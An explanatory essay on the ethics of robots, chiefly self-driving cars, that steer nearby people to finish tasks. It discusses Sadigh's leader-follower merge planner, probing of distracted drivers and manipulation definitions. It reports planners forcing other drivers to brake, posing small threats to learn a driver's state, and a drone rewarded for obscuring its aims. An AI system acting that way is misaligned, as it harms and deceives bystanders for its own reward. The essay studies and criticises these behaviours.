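# The ethics of robots that steer the people around them to get a task done

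## What it means for a robot to influence the people near it

Robots that share space with people, such as self-driving cars, aerial drones and household companions, can often finish a task sooner by changing what those people do. A self-driving car that has to move into a busy lane, for example, can wait for a gap, or it can edge across the line so that the driver behind brakes and makes one. Edging across is quicker for the car, but the driver behind loses a little time, feels some discomfort and perhaps faces a slightly higher chance of a collision. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) use this merge as their leading example in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* and warn that influence left "unregulated and uncontrolled" will harm the people around the robot. Many of those people are bystanders who neither own nor use the robot and never agreed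 to deal with it.

This harm can arise without anyone intending it, because of the way such robots choose their actions. A planner, the software that picks the car's next movements, searches for the actions with the highest task reward, a number that measures how well the job is going, such as distance covered minus a penalty for a crash. Other drivers' movements affect that number, so the planner also needs a human model, which predicts how a person will respond to each thing the robot might do. If the model predicts that the driver behind will brake when the car cuts in, then cutting in scores well. The driver's lost time and fright don't affect the score unless an engineer includes them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about AI in general, mainly with recommender systems and chatbots in mind. When a system's reward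 depends on what people do, and the system can easily change what they do, it will often have an incentive to change it.

### A definition with no place for the person's loss

Sagheb and colleagues formally define influence by comparing two robot policies, or rules for choosing the next action from what the robot has observed. A new policy is influential if it earns more expected task reward than the old one and the person departs from their usual behaviour when they encounter it. In their example, an autonomous car plans to stay in the right lane while an aggressive driver speeds along the left. When the car instead moves in front of the driver, the driver slows down and the car earns more reward, because its reward favours safe speeds.

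As written, the two conditions only have to hold at the same time. A car would meet both if its new policy picked a faster line through a junction and also happened to startle a cyclist into swerving, even though the swerve did not help the car. The informal wording is stricter because it requires the change in the person to be what helps the robot, and that is the better sense to keep. The cyclist's swerve is then a side effect, meaning a change in someone's behaviour that does not help the robot's task.

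Neither version contains any condition on whether the person gains or loses. The person does have a reward of their own in the mathematics, but in the standard planner it serves only for forecasting. The planner looks for the robot actions *a* that maximise

R(*a*, g(*a*)),

where R is the robot's total task reward and g(*a*) is the human model's prediction of what the person will do in response. In a common version, g assumes that people do whatever is best for themselves given the robot's move. The person's interests therefore enter the calculation as a means of predicting them, and they have no weight in what the robot maximises. For one simulated car, Sagheb and colleagues set the reward to the driver's speed with a minus sign, less ten points for a collision. The slower the driver went, the better the car scored.

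The definition covers that car whether it is holding back a speeder or obstructing someone who drives perfectly well, so calling an action influence doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. The definition also covers much that nobody would object to. Factory robots, for example, influence how workers do a job in ways that cut idle time. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), robots choose actions that lead a person to a point where their next move reveals their goal. A robot assistant could use that information to fetch the right part.

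### Two senses of "unregulated"

When Sagheb and colleagues warn about unregulated influence, they usually mean "regulate" as an engineer regulates a temperature, by keeping a quantity where the designer wants it, rather than by imposing rules. They object that existing planners use a fixed model of the human. The model predicts the same braking each time the car merges, but real drivers learn and may start to accelerate and close the gap. The robot then no longer controls its effect on people. Sagheb and colleagues propose a human model that allows for this learning, so that the robot's influence lasts.

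Influence can also be unregulated in the ordinary sense that no law, standard or design limit protects the person being influenced. This is the main ethical worry, and progress on the engineering problem does not automatically reduce it. Progress may even make it worse, since a robot with better control over its influence is better at changing what people do to suit its task. In the 2025 user studies by Sagheb and colleagues, success meant that people kept slowing down or giving way. Sagheb and colleagues do want robots to account for unintended effects on people's decisions, and an engineer can hardly limit the harm a car does using a model that predicts people's reactions wrongly. But accurate prediction only makes a limit possible, and someone still has to set it.

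Researchers currently seldom measure what such a limit would have to refer to. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) reviewed how researchers test planners that anticipate other drivers' reactions. Researchers usually measured the automated car's speed, acceleration, computing time and safety margins, mostly in simulations with no human driver. Few studies assessed whether the person in the next car felt safe.

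### Nudge, forcing and manipulation

Much depends on how the influence works. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used the word "nudge" for a way of steering people's choices that forbids nothing and is easy to avoid, such as putting the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria, and this is now its current meaning. A self-driving car nudges the driver behind it when it signals early and drifts towards the lane marking while that driver still has plenty of room. Many drivers will ease off, but those who would rather carry on can do so and lose nothing.

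Thaler and Sunstein intended nudges to serve the chooser's own good. *Nudging for Good*, in which Borenstein and Arkin apply the idea to companion robots, distinguishes between nudging a user for that user's own good and nudging for the good of society. A merging car that nudges other drivers so that it can reach its exit sooner does neither, so its influence is mild like a nudge's but lacks the usual justification.

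Forcing leaves the person no acceptable alternative, as when the car cuts into a gap so short that the driver behind must brake or crash. The driver technically still has a choice, but as Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) point out in *SHAPE*, attaching a severe enough consequence to an option in effect removes it. Philosophers have called this coercion. Sagheb and colleagues describe their merging car as "nudging" into the lane, but whether it really nudges depends on the gap and the speeds, however gentle the steering looks. Many merges fall between nudging and forcing because the driver can refuse, but only by doing something awkward.

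Manipulation is steering that bypasses a person's judgement, for example by hiding its aim. Suppose a car's planner would brake if the driver behind held their speed, but the car moves sharply towards the gap as if it would not. The driver gives way because of a false belief. Sagheb and colleagues built a drone that comes close to this. They gave its planner extra reward for keeping people unsure what the drone was optimising for, which made it harder for them to tell when it would yield.

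Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised in March 2026) sorts most accounts into those that see it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. If pressure is enough, nagging counts as manipulation even though it hides nothing, and presumably so does tailgating a driver until they move over. For robots in traffic, it seems more useful to distinguish open pressure from hidden aims because they need different fixes. A robot can relieve pressure by leaving people more room, but it can only fix a bluff by signaling its intentions honestly.

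### Why a robot cannot leave people's behaviour alone

Engineers cannot avoid these issues by building a car that influences nobody, because the way a car drives on a shared road affects how people drive around it. Sagheb and colleagues observe that people may start to drive defensively and leave space for a car that keeps merging directly in front of them, and may start to drive aggressively around one that always yields. This aggression does not help the car, so it is a side effect rather than influence, but the engineers who made it yield still caused the aggression.

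Some evidence of this comes from real roads. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used recordings from Waymo robotaxis to compare 706 occasions when a driver cut in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 when a driver cut in front of another human-driven car nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of the others. The difference remained among events at similar speeds, at 7.51 against 9.25 metres.

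The paper offers two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will give way, or they may have learned, correctly, that it brakes smoothly and reliably, which makes a shorter gap in front of it less dangerous. The recordings do not show which explanation is right, or whether a given driver had recognised the car as automated. Gaps under 5 metres made up 9.1% of cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 14.4% of the others, which counts against the idea that drivers generally bully it. The cut-ins in front of the Waymo car also clustered at highway speeds, while the others included more city driving, and matching on speed may not remove every difference between those roads.

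A theoretical result points the same way. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) models the gaps between cars as random, with an exponential distribution. Let *b* be the smallest gap that a driver would take in an ordinary lane change, and *c* the smallest they would take when they count on an automated car to yield. The chance that a gap falls between the two is

e^(−λ*c*) − e^(−λ*b*),

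where a larger λ means shorter gaps on average. This is above zero whenever *c* is smaller than *b*. So as long as automated cars are more cautious than the average human driver, some cut-ins will happen only because of that caution. The proof leaves the number of such cut-ins open, and the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that drivers have the lower threshold. It is best read as a reason to expect the effect that Alhuraish and colleagues measured.

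Where people live may also affect how much they take advantage of a considerate machine. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had people play a game for money in which a partner first took a risk by trusting them. The players could then split the winnings, 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the partner with nothing. In the United States, 75% split with a human partner and only 34% with an AI. In Japan, the figures were 66% and 56%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These were online games, so the numbers do not carry over to traffic, but they suggest that a car with one fixed level of politeness could be treated quite differently in the two countries.

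Robots inevitably affect the people near them, but this does not entitle their designers to pick whichever effect suits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the case of Jones, who is riding to a job interview on a packed subway train and is bound to bump into people. He takes advantage of this to shove a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The shove is wrong even though some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, a self-driving car can affect other drivers wrongly even though it is bound to affect them somehow.

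### Five questions for judging a case

Five questions help compare one way of affecting people with another: who bears what burden, against which baseline, for whose benefit, whether the person can notice and refuse, and what happens when the robot does the same thing repeatedly. These overlap with the reasons that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues collect for thinking influence wrong, which are secrecy, harm, loss of agency, breach of privacy and service to outside interests. Their list has no separate heading for repetition, which comes up constantly in a merge, whereas privacy hardly does.

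The harms include delay, hard braking, fright and crash risk, and they can extend to people further back who brake in turn. Scarì and colleagues propose recording how safe a driver felt, how hard they had to work and how aggressive the other car seemed to them. Calling any of this a loss requires a baseline to compare the person's outcome with. Carroll and colleagues note that people change anyway, often for the better, so how things stood before the robot acted is an imperfect baseline. For a merge, the baseline might be an empty lane or the same merge with a human at the wheel, which is the comparison Scarì and colleagues use. The choice can change whether an effect counts as a loss. A planner can also use a baseline in its own calculations, as in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018).

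Who benefits from influence matters even when the harm is small. For Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, influence can be wrong because it puts someone else's interests ahead of those of the person influenced, whether or not that person ends up worse off. A car has less justification for slowing another driver to save its passenger ten seconds than for slowing the same driver to protect a child on a crossing.

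Carroll and colleagues point out that a person who does not notice the steering cannot consent to it and may fail to resist it. A person who does notice may still be unable to refuse, which is the problem with forcing. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) ask whether even users of social robots, who at least know they are dealing with a robot, can learn enough about its influence to give informed consent. The driver behind a merging car is in a worse position, because nobody asks for the driver's consent.

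Repetition can turn a trivial harm into a serious one, because a fleet of cars may make the same merge thousands of times a day and the people around it adapt. Evidence from real roads is scarcest on the effects of this repetition. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), there are not yet large-scale data that follow drivers over time as automated cars become more common.

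## A self-driving car that merges so that the driver behind must brake

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents one of the first planners built to use a car's effect on other drivers. Earlier planners mostly treated other cars as moving obstacles. They assumed that another car would hold its speed, follow one of a few known paths, or stray within fixed bounds, according to *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), the doctoral thesis that sets out the 2016 planner in full. These planners predicted where the other car would go and then kept out of its way, and nothing the robot did could change the prediction.

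This makes a car overly cautious. On a busy road, a gap often opens only after someone has started to move over, so a car that waits for the gap may wait a long time. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes cars that never get to merge on a highway or that get stuck at four-way stops. Dragan helped design the 2016 planner, which avoids the problem by letting the prediction depend on the robot's own plan.

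### Learning a driver's reward from their driving

To predict how a driver will react, the planner needs an estimate of what the driver wants. This estimate comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with recorded behaviour and finds a reward that would explain it. The method is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns a lot of it.

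Sadigh assumes that a driver's reward is a weighted sum of five features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and closeness to other cars. Engineers choose the features by hand, and the recordings determine the weights. A driver who often follows closely, for example, would get a small penalty for closeness. To allow for imperfect driving, the method treats the probability of a stretch of driving as proportional to e^D, where D is the driver's total reward, so driving with a higher reward is more probable. The method then picks the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

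The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed precomputed routes. Those cars never reacted to the driver, so the data contain no negotiation over a gap. The features also leave out fright and annoyance, so the learned reward is at best a crude measure of the driver's welfare.

### A game in which the robot moves first

A merge could in principle be modeled as a full game, in which the car and the driver each plan while anticipating the other. Sadigh abandons this approach because it requires too much computation and because people do not solve games in everyday tasks. Such a game can also have several equilibria, or stable combinations of plans, and the car would lack information about which one the driver had in mind.

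The planner uses a leader-follower game instead, also known as a Stackelberg game. The robot commits to a plan, and the driver makes the best response to it. As before, *a* stands for the robot's actions, here its steering and acceleration over the next few moments, R for its total reward and g(*a*) for the predicted response. Let *h* be the driver's steering and acceleration over the same time. Both R and the driver's reward D also depend on where the cars are now and how fast they are going. The planner then solves

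g(*a*) = the *h* that maximises D(*a*, *h*)

chosen plan = the *a* that maximises R(*a*, g(*a*)).

The planner predicts the driver's best response to each plan it considers, then picks the plan that gives the best result for the robot's objective after that response. The optimisation is nested because the planner must solve the driver's problem again for each plan. The car carries out only the first step of the chosen plan, observes what the driver does, and plans again.

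The search works by adjusting a plan little by little in whichever direction raises R. The effect of a small adjustment is

dR/d*a* = ∂R/∂*a* + (∂R/∂*h*) × (dg/d*a*).

The term ∂R/∂*a* is what the robot gains directly, with the driver's behaviour held fixed. The product is what it gains by way of the driver: how much a change in the driver's behaviour helps the robot, times how much the robot's adjustment changes that behaviour. A planner that treats cars as obstacles in effect sets dg/d*a* to zero. The newer planner computes it from the fact that, at the driver's best response, small changes in *h* no longer improve D. This gives

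dg/d*a* = −(∂²D/∂*h*²)⁻¹ × ∂²D/∂*h*∂*a*.

The robot's incentive to influence the driver comes entirely from the product term.

The driver in this model is rather compliant. They know the robot's short-term plan, adapt to it, and never speed up to scare the robot off. Sadigh accepts that the model would not work well in adversarial situations, but defends it as good enough for everyday ones.

### A merge with invented numbers

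This example uses invented numbers and allows only two plans and two responses. The robot is trying to move into a lane where a driver is approaching.

| Robot's plan | Driver's response | Driver's reward | Robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | Brake | −5 | 10 |
| Merge ahead | Hold speed | −100 | −100 |
| Merge behind | Brake | −5 | 4 |
| Merge behind | Hold speed | 0 | 6 |

If the robot merges ahead, the driver can either brake and lose 5 or hold their speed and lose 100 in a crash, so the planner predicts braking. If the robot merges behind, the driver does best by carrying on. The planner therefore scores merging ahead at 10 and merging behind at 6, and merges ahead.

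A planner that predicted the driver would hold their speed whatever happened would compare −100 with 6 and merge behind. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows the same contrast, with the car merging behind when it treats the driver as a moving obstacle and ahead when it predicts that the driver will brake.

The driver's loss of 5 affects the result only because it is smaller than 100. If the driver had to brake violently and lost 50, the robot would still merge ahead. With the original loss of 5, adding the two rewards would reverse the choice, since merging ahead gives a total of 5 and merging behind gives 6. The planner does not add them, although later planners include a courtesy term for this purpose.

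### Manoeuvres that nobody programmed

Sadigh and colleagues found that the planner produced manoeuvres that no engineer had programmed. It merged in front of a driver to slow them down, and it blocked two lanes so that the driver behind moved into a third. At an intersection it backed up slightly, which got the other driver to go first.

The car backs up because its planner models the other driver as disliking being close to other cars, so more room makes going first more attractive. The move looks polite, though the planner contains no model of gestures or communication. It is close to a nudge, because the driver can still wait with little inconvenience. Blocking two lanes leaves the driver less choice, and merging ahead can amount to forcing if the gap is short. The same optimisation produces all three behaviours, and it is not built to favour the gentler ones.

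The behaviour was "not programmed" only in a limited sense. In the main tests, described in the thesis, the engineers specified the effect they wanted, and the planner computed only how to bring it about. To a reward for driving fast and avoiding collisions, they added a term for the human driver's behaviour, such as a penalty that grew with the square of the driver's speed. Sadigh and colleagues also report that the car merges in front of people simply to reach its goal faster. This second case matters more for ordinary traffic, because a manufacturer will certainly ask for a car that arrives on time but is unlikely to ask for one that slows people down.

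### Ten drivers in a simulator

To see whether real people would respond as predicted, Sadigh recruited ten participants, two women and eight men, all with a licence and at least two years of driving experience. They used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car, which they saw from above. The automated car's reward included a term for affecting the participants in some runs but not in the control runs.

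The participants drove significantly slower, measured by squared speed, when the automated car was trying to slow them (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). They also moved further left when the car's reward favoured the left, and further right when it favoured the right. At the intersection, significantly more of them went first when the car was trying to get them to. Their reactions did not match the model exactly. In the slowing task, for instance, they slowed down, but their speed did not follow that of a simulated driver who behaved exactly as the model predicted.

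This is good evidence that the planner can steer people in a simulator, but weaker evidence about how many people it can steer, because the study took repeated measurements from only ten. We also can't tell from speed, position and order of crossing whether anyone felt startled or pushed around. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, compare such top-down simulators to video games. People using them face no danger, feel no motion and don't see a car loom up in front of them, so they may well react differently on a road.

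It is also less clear that the study showed a gain in efficiency. Dragan summarises it as showing that the robot gets a significantly higher reward than when it treats the person as an obstacle. But according to the thesis, the two cars in the study had different rewards, and the study measured success by an effect that only one of them was trying to have. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the extended version of the work, provides better support. It reports that the car is more efficient than one that treats the driver as a moving obstacle.

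### Checking whether the driver is paying attention

The 2016 planner applies a single learned reward to every driver, which is risky when some of them are looking at their phones. In a companion paper, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave the car two driver models, one attentive and one distracted. The distracted driver has the same kind of reward but puts less weight on avoiding collisions. The car keeps a probability for each type and updates it by the rule

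new probability of a type ∝ old probability × chance that this type would act as the driver just did.

The car also earns reward for becoming less uncertain. If *b* is its current set of probabilities and *b*′ the set after the next observation, its reward at each step is

H(*b*) − H(*b*′) + λ × (the usual driving reward),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when both types are equally likely. The number λ sets how much the ordinary goals, including avoiding collisions, count against learning about the driver.

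A car with this reward edges into the next lane to see how the driver there reacts. An attentive driver slows down, or speeds up to get past, while a distracted one tends to carry on as before. In the user study, the car then moved back into its own lane if the driver was distracted. At an intersection it inched forward, and with distracted drivers it stopped and even backed up to make room. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) presents a similar lane change, in which the car does not merge if it senses that the other driver is distracted.

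Eight people aged 21 to 26 took part, again in a simulator, and played a phone game during the distracted runs. On average, the car estimated a 0.66 probability that a driver was attentive when the driver was attentive, and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. These averages include runs in which the car only observed the driver. Its estimates were more accurate for both attentive and distracted drivers when it probed.

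Holding back from a distracted driver is an improvement over assuming that everyone will brake, but testing whether a driver is distracted carries some risk. The two driver models differ only in how strongly they avoid collisions, so their predictions differ most when a collision is possible. The car therefore learns about a driver by posing a small threat, sometimes to a person who is not looking. Sadigh reports that the ordinary driving reward was not always enough to keep these experiments safe, and that the car sometimes came dangerously close to the other vehicle or collided with it. Sadigh and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether people would accept being probed, and that probing could make a defensive driver more aggressive.

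### When the driver does not brake as predicted

A merge that depends on someone else braking is safe only if they brake. In the example above, suppose there is a probability *p* that the driver holds their speed when the robot merges ahead. The robot's average reward for merging ahead is then

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*,

which exceeds the 6 for merging behind only if *p* is below about 3.6%. The basic 2016 planner doesn't make this calculation. It plans on the driver's single best response, as if *p* were zero. Because it replans constantly, it can abort a merge when the driver fails to slow down, but by then the car may already be partly in the lane. And if the gamble fails, the driver behind is in the crash too.

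The predictions may not be accurate enough. Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt the driver model from the 2016 planner, with small changes, and compared its predictions with recordings of real highway traffic. It predicted the right kind of manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or following the car ahead, only 40% of the time. It also carried out manoeuvres in ways that were inconsistent with the recorded drivers' behaviour. The test covered the driver model alone, and some errors would be harmless to a car that keeps replanning, so the result does not mean that 60% of merges would go wrong. Still, the model's low accuracy makes it a poor basis for deciding to pull out in front of someone.

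Predictions of what a driver will do can be wrong because they assume that people choose what is best for them, with some random error. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) tested drivers approaching a traffic light that might turn red. Many preferred the safer action even when another had a better expected result, and a model based on that assumption could not explain why. A model that allowed people to misjudge risks predicted their behavior better. When people did act optimally, the two models were equally accurate.

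Sadigh also examined how wrong the learned reward has to be before a seemingly safe plan leads to a crash. Suppose that, for any stretch of driving, the driver's true reward differs from the learned one by less than δ. The driver's real choice may then score up to 2δ lower than the predicted choice under the learned reward, which may overrate the predicted choice and underrate the real one, each by up to δ. A computer can search all the responses within that margin for the one that is worst for the robot.

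In a simulated intersection, the robot car's plan was safe if the driver followed the learned reward exactly. When the driver could deviate from that reward by a δ of 0.015, the worst-case driver came closer to the robot, and at 0.05 the two cars collided. The threshold for a safety violation was 0.025 at the intersection and 0.11 in a lane change. Sadigh then asked a person to compare pairs of trajectories 100 times and used the answers to estimate a realistic δ of 0.1, with a stated confidence of 0.74. That estimate was just under the lane-change threshold but four times the intersection threshold.

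The example with two responses doesn't show this kind of fragility, because braking and crashing are so far apart in reward. A real driver has many responses in between, such as braking half a second later or a little less hard. The model may rate these almost as highly as the predicted response, but they may be enough to cause a collision. The predictions can also go out of date as drivers learn. According to *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), merging in front of speeding drivers may slow them only the first few times.

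### The case for cars that plan this way

Sadigh argues that influencing other drivers makes automated cars "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". The argument for efficiency is fairly strong. Human drivers edge into lanes and expect others to make room, and a car that cannot do the same will sometimes get stuck. But "efficient" here describes only the robot. In the invented example, the robot gains 4 by merging ahead of the driver instead of behind, and the driver loses 5. A car can therefore be more efficient in this sense while the traffic around it gets worse. Whether the driver behind has grounds for complaint is a separate question.

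The safety argument is that a car that anticipates people's reactions can act in ways that prompt safe reactions. For example, it can back up to show that it is not about to enter an intersection, or stay out of the way of a driver who isn't looking. A planner that treats other drivers only as moving obstacles has no reason to back up as a signal and cannot recognise that a driver isn't looking. Timid cars may also be hard for other people to read. Sadigh and colleagues describe their behaviour as opaque as well as defensive.

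However, Sadigh and colleagues describe the older approach as "physically safe" in the 2018 version, and the studies of the newer one tested mainly whether people reacted as intended and whether the car could detect who was distracted. They did not measure crash rates on real roads. The claim that these cars are safer in many settings is plausible for the gentler manoeuvres, but it is much less well supported for merges that rely on another driver braking.

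The planner also considers only one human driver at a time. Sadigh calls this an even bigger limitation than the simple simulator, and says it isn't clear how to formulate the problem when several drivers react to one another. In a real merge, the driver who brakes usually has someone behind them who must also brake, and the planner doesn't predict what that person will do.

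## Whether the forced merge wrongs the driver behind

Suppose a self-driving car with one passenger has to leave a lane that is about to end. It could wait about ten seconds for a comfortable gap in the next lane, but it moves into a short gap straight away because its planner predicts that the driver behind will brake. The driver brakes moderately and loses two seconds, and nobody gets hurt. These figures are invented, but most drivers will have been on both sides of a merge like this.

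Much of the philosophy of self-driving cars has concentrated on "trolley cases", in which a car must choose whom to kill. Himmelreich (2018) thinks that mundane driving raises ethical problems of its own, partly because it happens on such a large scale. On that view, the merge is worth discussing even though little goes wrong in it.

### Why the merge is forcing and not manipulation

The merge forces the driver behind to brake rather than nudging them, because a driver who held their speed would crash. Carroll and colleagues point out that coercion, unlike manipulation, leaves a person's judgement intact. The merge leaves the driver's judgement intact too, and the plan relies on it, because a driver who misread the situation might not brake.

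If the driver had enough room to hold their speed and merely end up closer to the car than they liked, the merge would pressure them but not force them to brake. If the driver saw the car signal, had time to think and chose to let it in by braking for the same two seconds, Carroll and colleagues would call that persuasion, because the driver knew about the influence and agreed to it.

The merge may also count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues identify four features that matter to definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, harm and covertness. The car has an incentive to merge because the driver's braking raises its reward. The merge does some harm because it delays the driver by two seconds. It also meets one definition of intent that they discuss, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits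 from it. The planner could have waited, observes how the driver responds, predicts the braking and gets a higher reward because of it. These tests are much easier to apply to a planner whose engineers have written out its reward and its human model than to a language model, whose goals and predictions nobody can easily inspect.

The forced merge happens in the open, and Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which deals with chatbots, likewise defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. The driver behind can see the car coming and tell that its objective is to merge. They may not know that a computer is driving, or how it predicted their reaction, but that doesn't seem to be enough to make the merge covert. Shoppers, similarly, understand what a sale sign is for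 without knowing how the shop chose the discount.

The 2016 planner models the driver as knowing the car's short-term plan, so its merge does not depend on the driver being wrong about anything. This suggests a practical test for manipulation, which is whether the plan would still work on a driver who knew what the car was going to do and why. The forced merge would still work, but a bluff would fail because the driver would know that the car was going to back off and would hold their speed.

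The test also identifies a less obvious case. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a simulated car that speeds up on the ramp to find out what kind of drivers are nearby. In one run, a driver accelerated half a second later to keep the car out, and the car then merged ahead of a more conservative driver further back. Real drivers would see the acceleration but might not realise that the car was checking who would yield. Those who did might speed up just to look tougher, so this tactic comes closer to manipulation than the plain merge does.

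Being open about force does not make it acceptable, and planners may favor it. Carroll and colleagues observe that coercion can be attractive because its results are more certain. A driver who can comfortably brake or keep going might do either, whereas a driver facing a crash will nearly always brake. But the consequences are far worse when force fails, so a planner that accounts for its own uncertainty might or might not choose it.

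### Adding up the seconds

The simplest defence of the merge is that the passenger gains ten seconds and the driver behind loses two, a net gain of eight seconds. The gain may be larger if the car would otherwise have stopped at the end of its lane and held up everyone behind it. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, calls this reasoning the paradigm of reasonableness. Fletcher is writing about tort law, which decides when people must pay for injuries they cause. Under this paradigm, someone who takes a risk that benefits society on balance owes its victims nothing.

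The sum is less certain than it looks because drivers further back may also have to brake. If five of them lose two seconds each, the total loss rises to twelve seconds and the merge no longer benefits traffic as a whole. The basic planner never calculates this total, so any overall benefit is partly luck.

Even a correct total doesn't show who bears the losses. Suppose a commuter drives past a busy ramp and has to brake for ten such merges every working day. Over 240 working days, the commuter loses 80 minutes. The robotaxi passengers who gain time may be different people, and their gain does nothing for the commuter. Fletcher makes a similar complaint about streetcars that occasionally jump the tracks. Preventing this might raise fares so much that the accidents are worth tolerating overall, but it is hard to see why some people should be hit so that passengers can travel cheaply.

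*Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2022) argues that manufacturers should distribute risk fairly as well as reduce deaths and injuries. On this view, manufacturers may not program cars to systematically favor their occupants' interests over those of people in other vehicles. A planner that gives no weight to the loss of the driver behind seems to do that. Moderate braking carries little risk, so the unfairness in a single merge is small, but it recurs in every merge the car makes.

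A car can share risk more fairly with only a small increase in its own. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) simulated 683 traffic scenarios, including merges, with planners that differed in whose risk they counted. They defined risk as the expected severity of a collision, which can be higher for a cyclist than for the people in a car. Compared with a planner that counted only its own risk, one that averaged its own risk with everyone else's lowered the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised its own by 7.5% to 8.7%. These results suggest that designers can choose how risk is divided, but they don't cover forced braking, because the other vehicles in the simulations did not react to the car.

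### Relying on the driver's wish to avoid a crash

In the forced merge, the plan depends on the driver behind braking, because that makes the gap big enough. If the car had instead entered a long gap and splashed the windscreen behind, the splash would have been a side effect, since the plan would have worked just as well without it. According to the doctrine of double effect, which Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues mention in discussing intent, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The driver behind could therefore object that the car merged by using their wish not to crash.

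The objection that the car uses the driver is a real one, but the merge is a mild example of using someone. The car gains nothing from the driver's presence and would merge more easily into an empty lane. Forcing the merge is more like elbowing a person aside to reach a door, which is rude, than standing on their back to reach a window. The merge also works just as well if the driver brakes calmly, so engineers could reduce the fright without giving up the merge, for instance by having the car signal earlier.

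Defenders of the merge can also point out that human drivers force merges all the time, and that dense traffic requires it. Sagheb and colleagues consider influence often necessary for smooth interaction. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) suggests that people might not yield to a car that never pressures them. In the model's mixed equilibrium, a cyclist who meets a human driver rides on only about 6% of the time, because the driver might not stop, but always rides on when meeting an automated car, because the model assumes that car will always stop. The 6% figure depends on the payoffs chosen for the model.

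Some evidence also comes from a real vehicle. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested whether an automated car can avoid getting stuck by making credible threats. The threat can be a very small risk of collision or a larger risk of something less serious, such as coming uncomfortably close. A game-theoretic model of this contest fitted the pedestrians' behaviour well under controlled safety conditions. The pedestrians seemed to protect their personal space as well as avoid collisions.

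This result supports only part of the defence. It suggests that a car needs some way to make people take it seriously, but that discomfort may be enough without the threat of a crash. Drivers may respond differently from pedestrians, but a merging car could try drifting towards the lane marking first. Necessity is also a much better excuse for a car that would otherwise be stuck for minutes than for one that would wait ten seconds.

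It also matters whether the person being steered did anything to provoke it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, had people drive alongside a virtual self-driving car that punished bullying, and found that this discouraged them from bullying it. Bullying gives the car a reason to push back, but the driver behind in the merge has only been driving along their lane.

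The comparison with human drivers is weaker than it appears, because people's driving is not a good moral standard. Some of it would be indefensible in a self-driving car. The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars* cites research from Portland in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and the black pedestrians waited a third longer.

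Human drivers also sometimes have an excuse that a manufacturer lacks. Fletcher describes a cab driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman, although there were pedestrians nearby. The court excused him because no one could fairly expect him to stay in the cab. A driver who panics at the end of a lane has a much weaker version of this excuse, and a company that decides months earlier how its cars will merge has none. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, notes that programming lets us settle in advance how to distribute risk, whereas previously we could only judge decisions made in the heat of the moment.

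### Costs that drivers impose on one another

Drivers put up with a good deal from each other because they expect the same in return. Fletcher's theory of liability, the paradigm of reciprocity, builds on this idea. People have to bear risks that they also impose on others. As Fletcher writes, "If we all drive, we must suffer the costs of ordinary driving." But they can claim compensation for an injury from a nonreciprocal risk, one that is greater in degree than the risks they create and different in kind. Two aircraft flying near each other impose similar risks on each other, while an aircraft flying over a house imposes a risk that the homeowner does not return.

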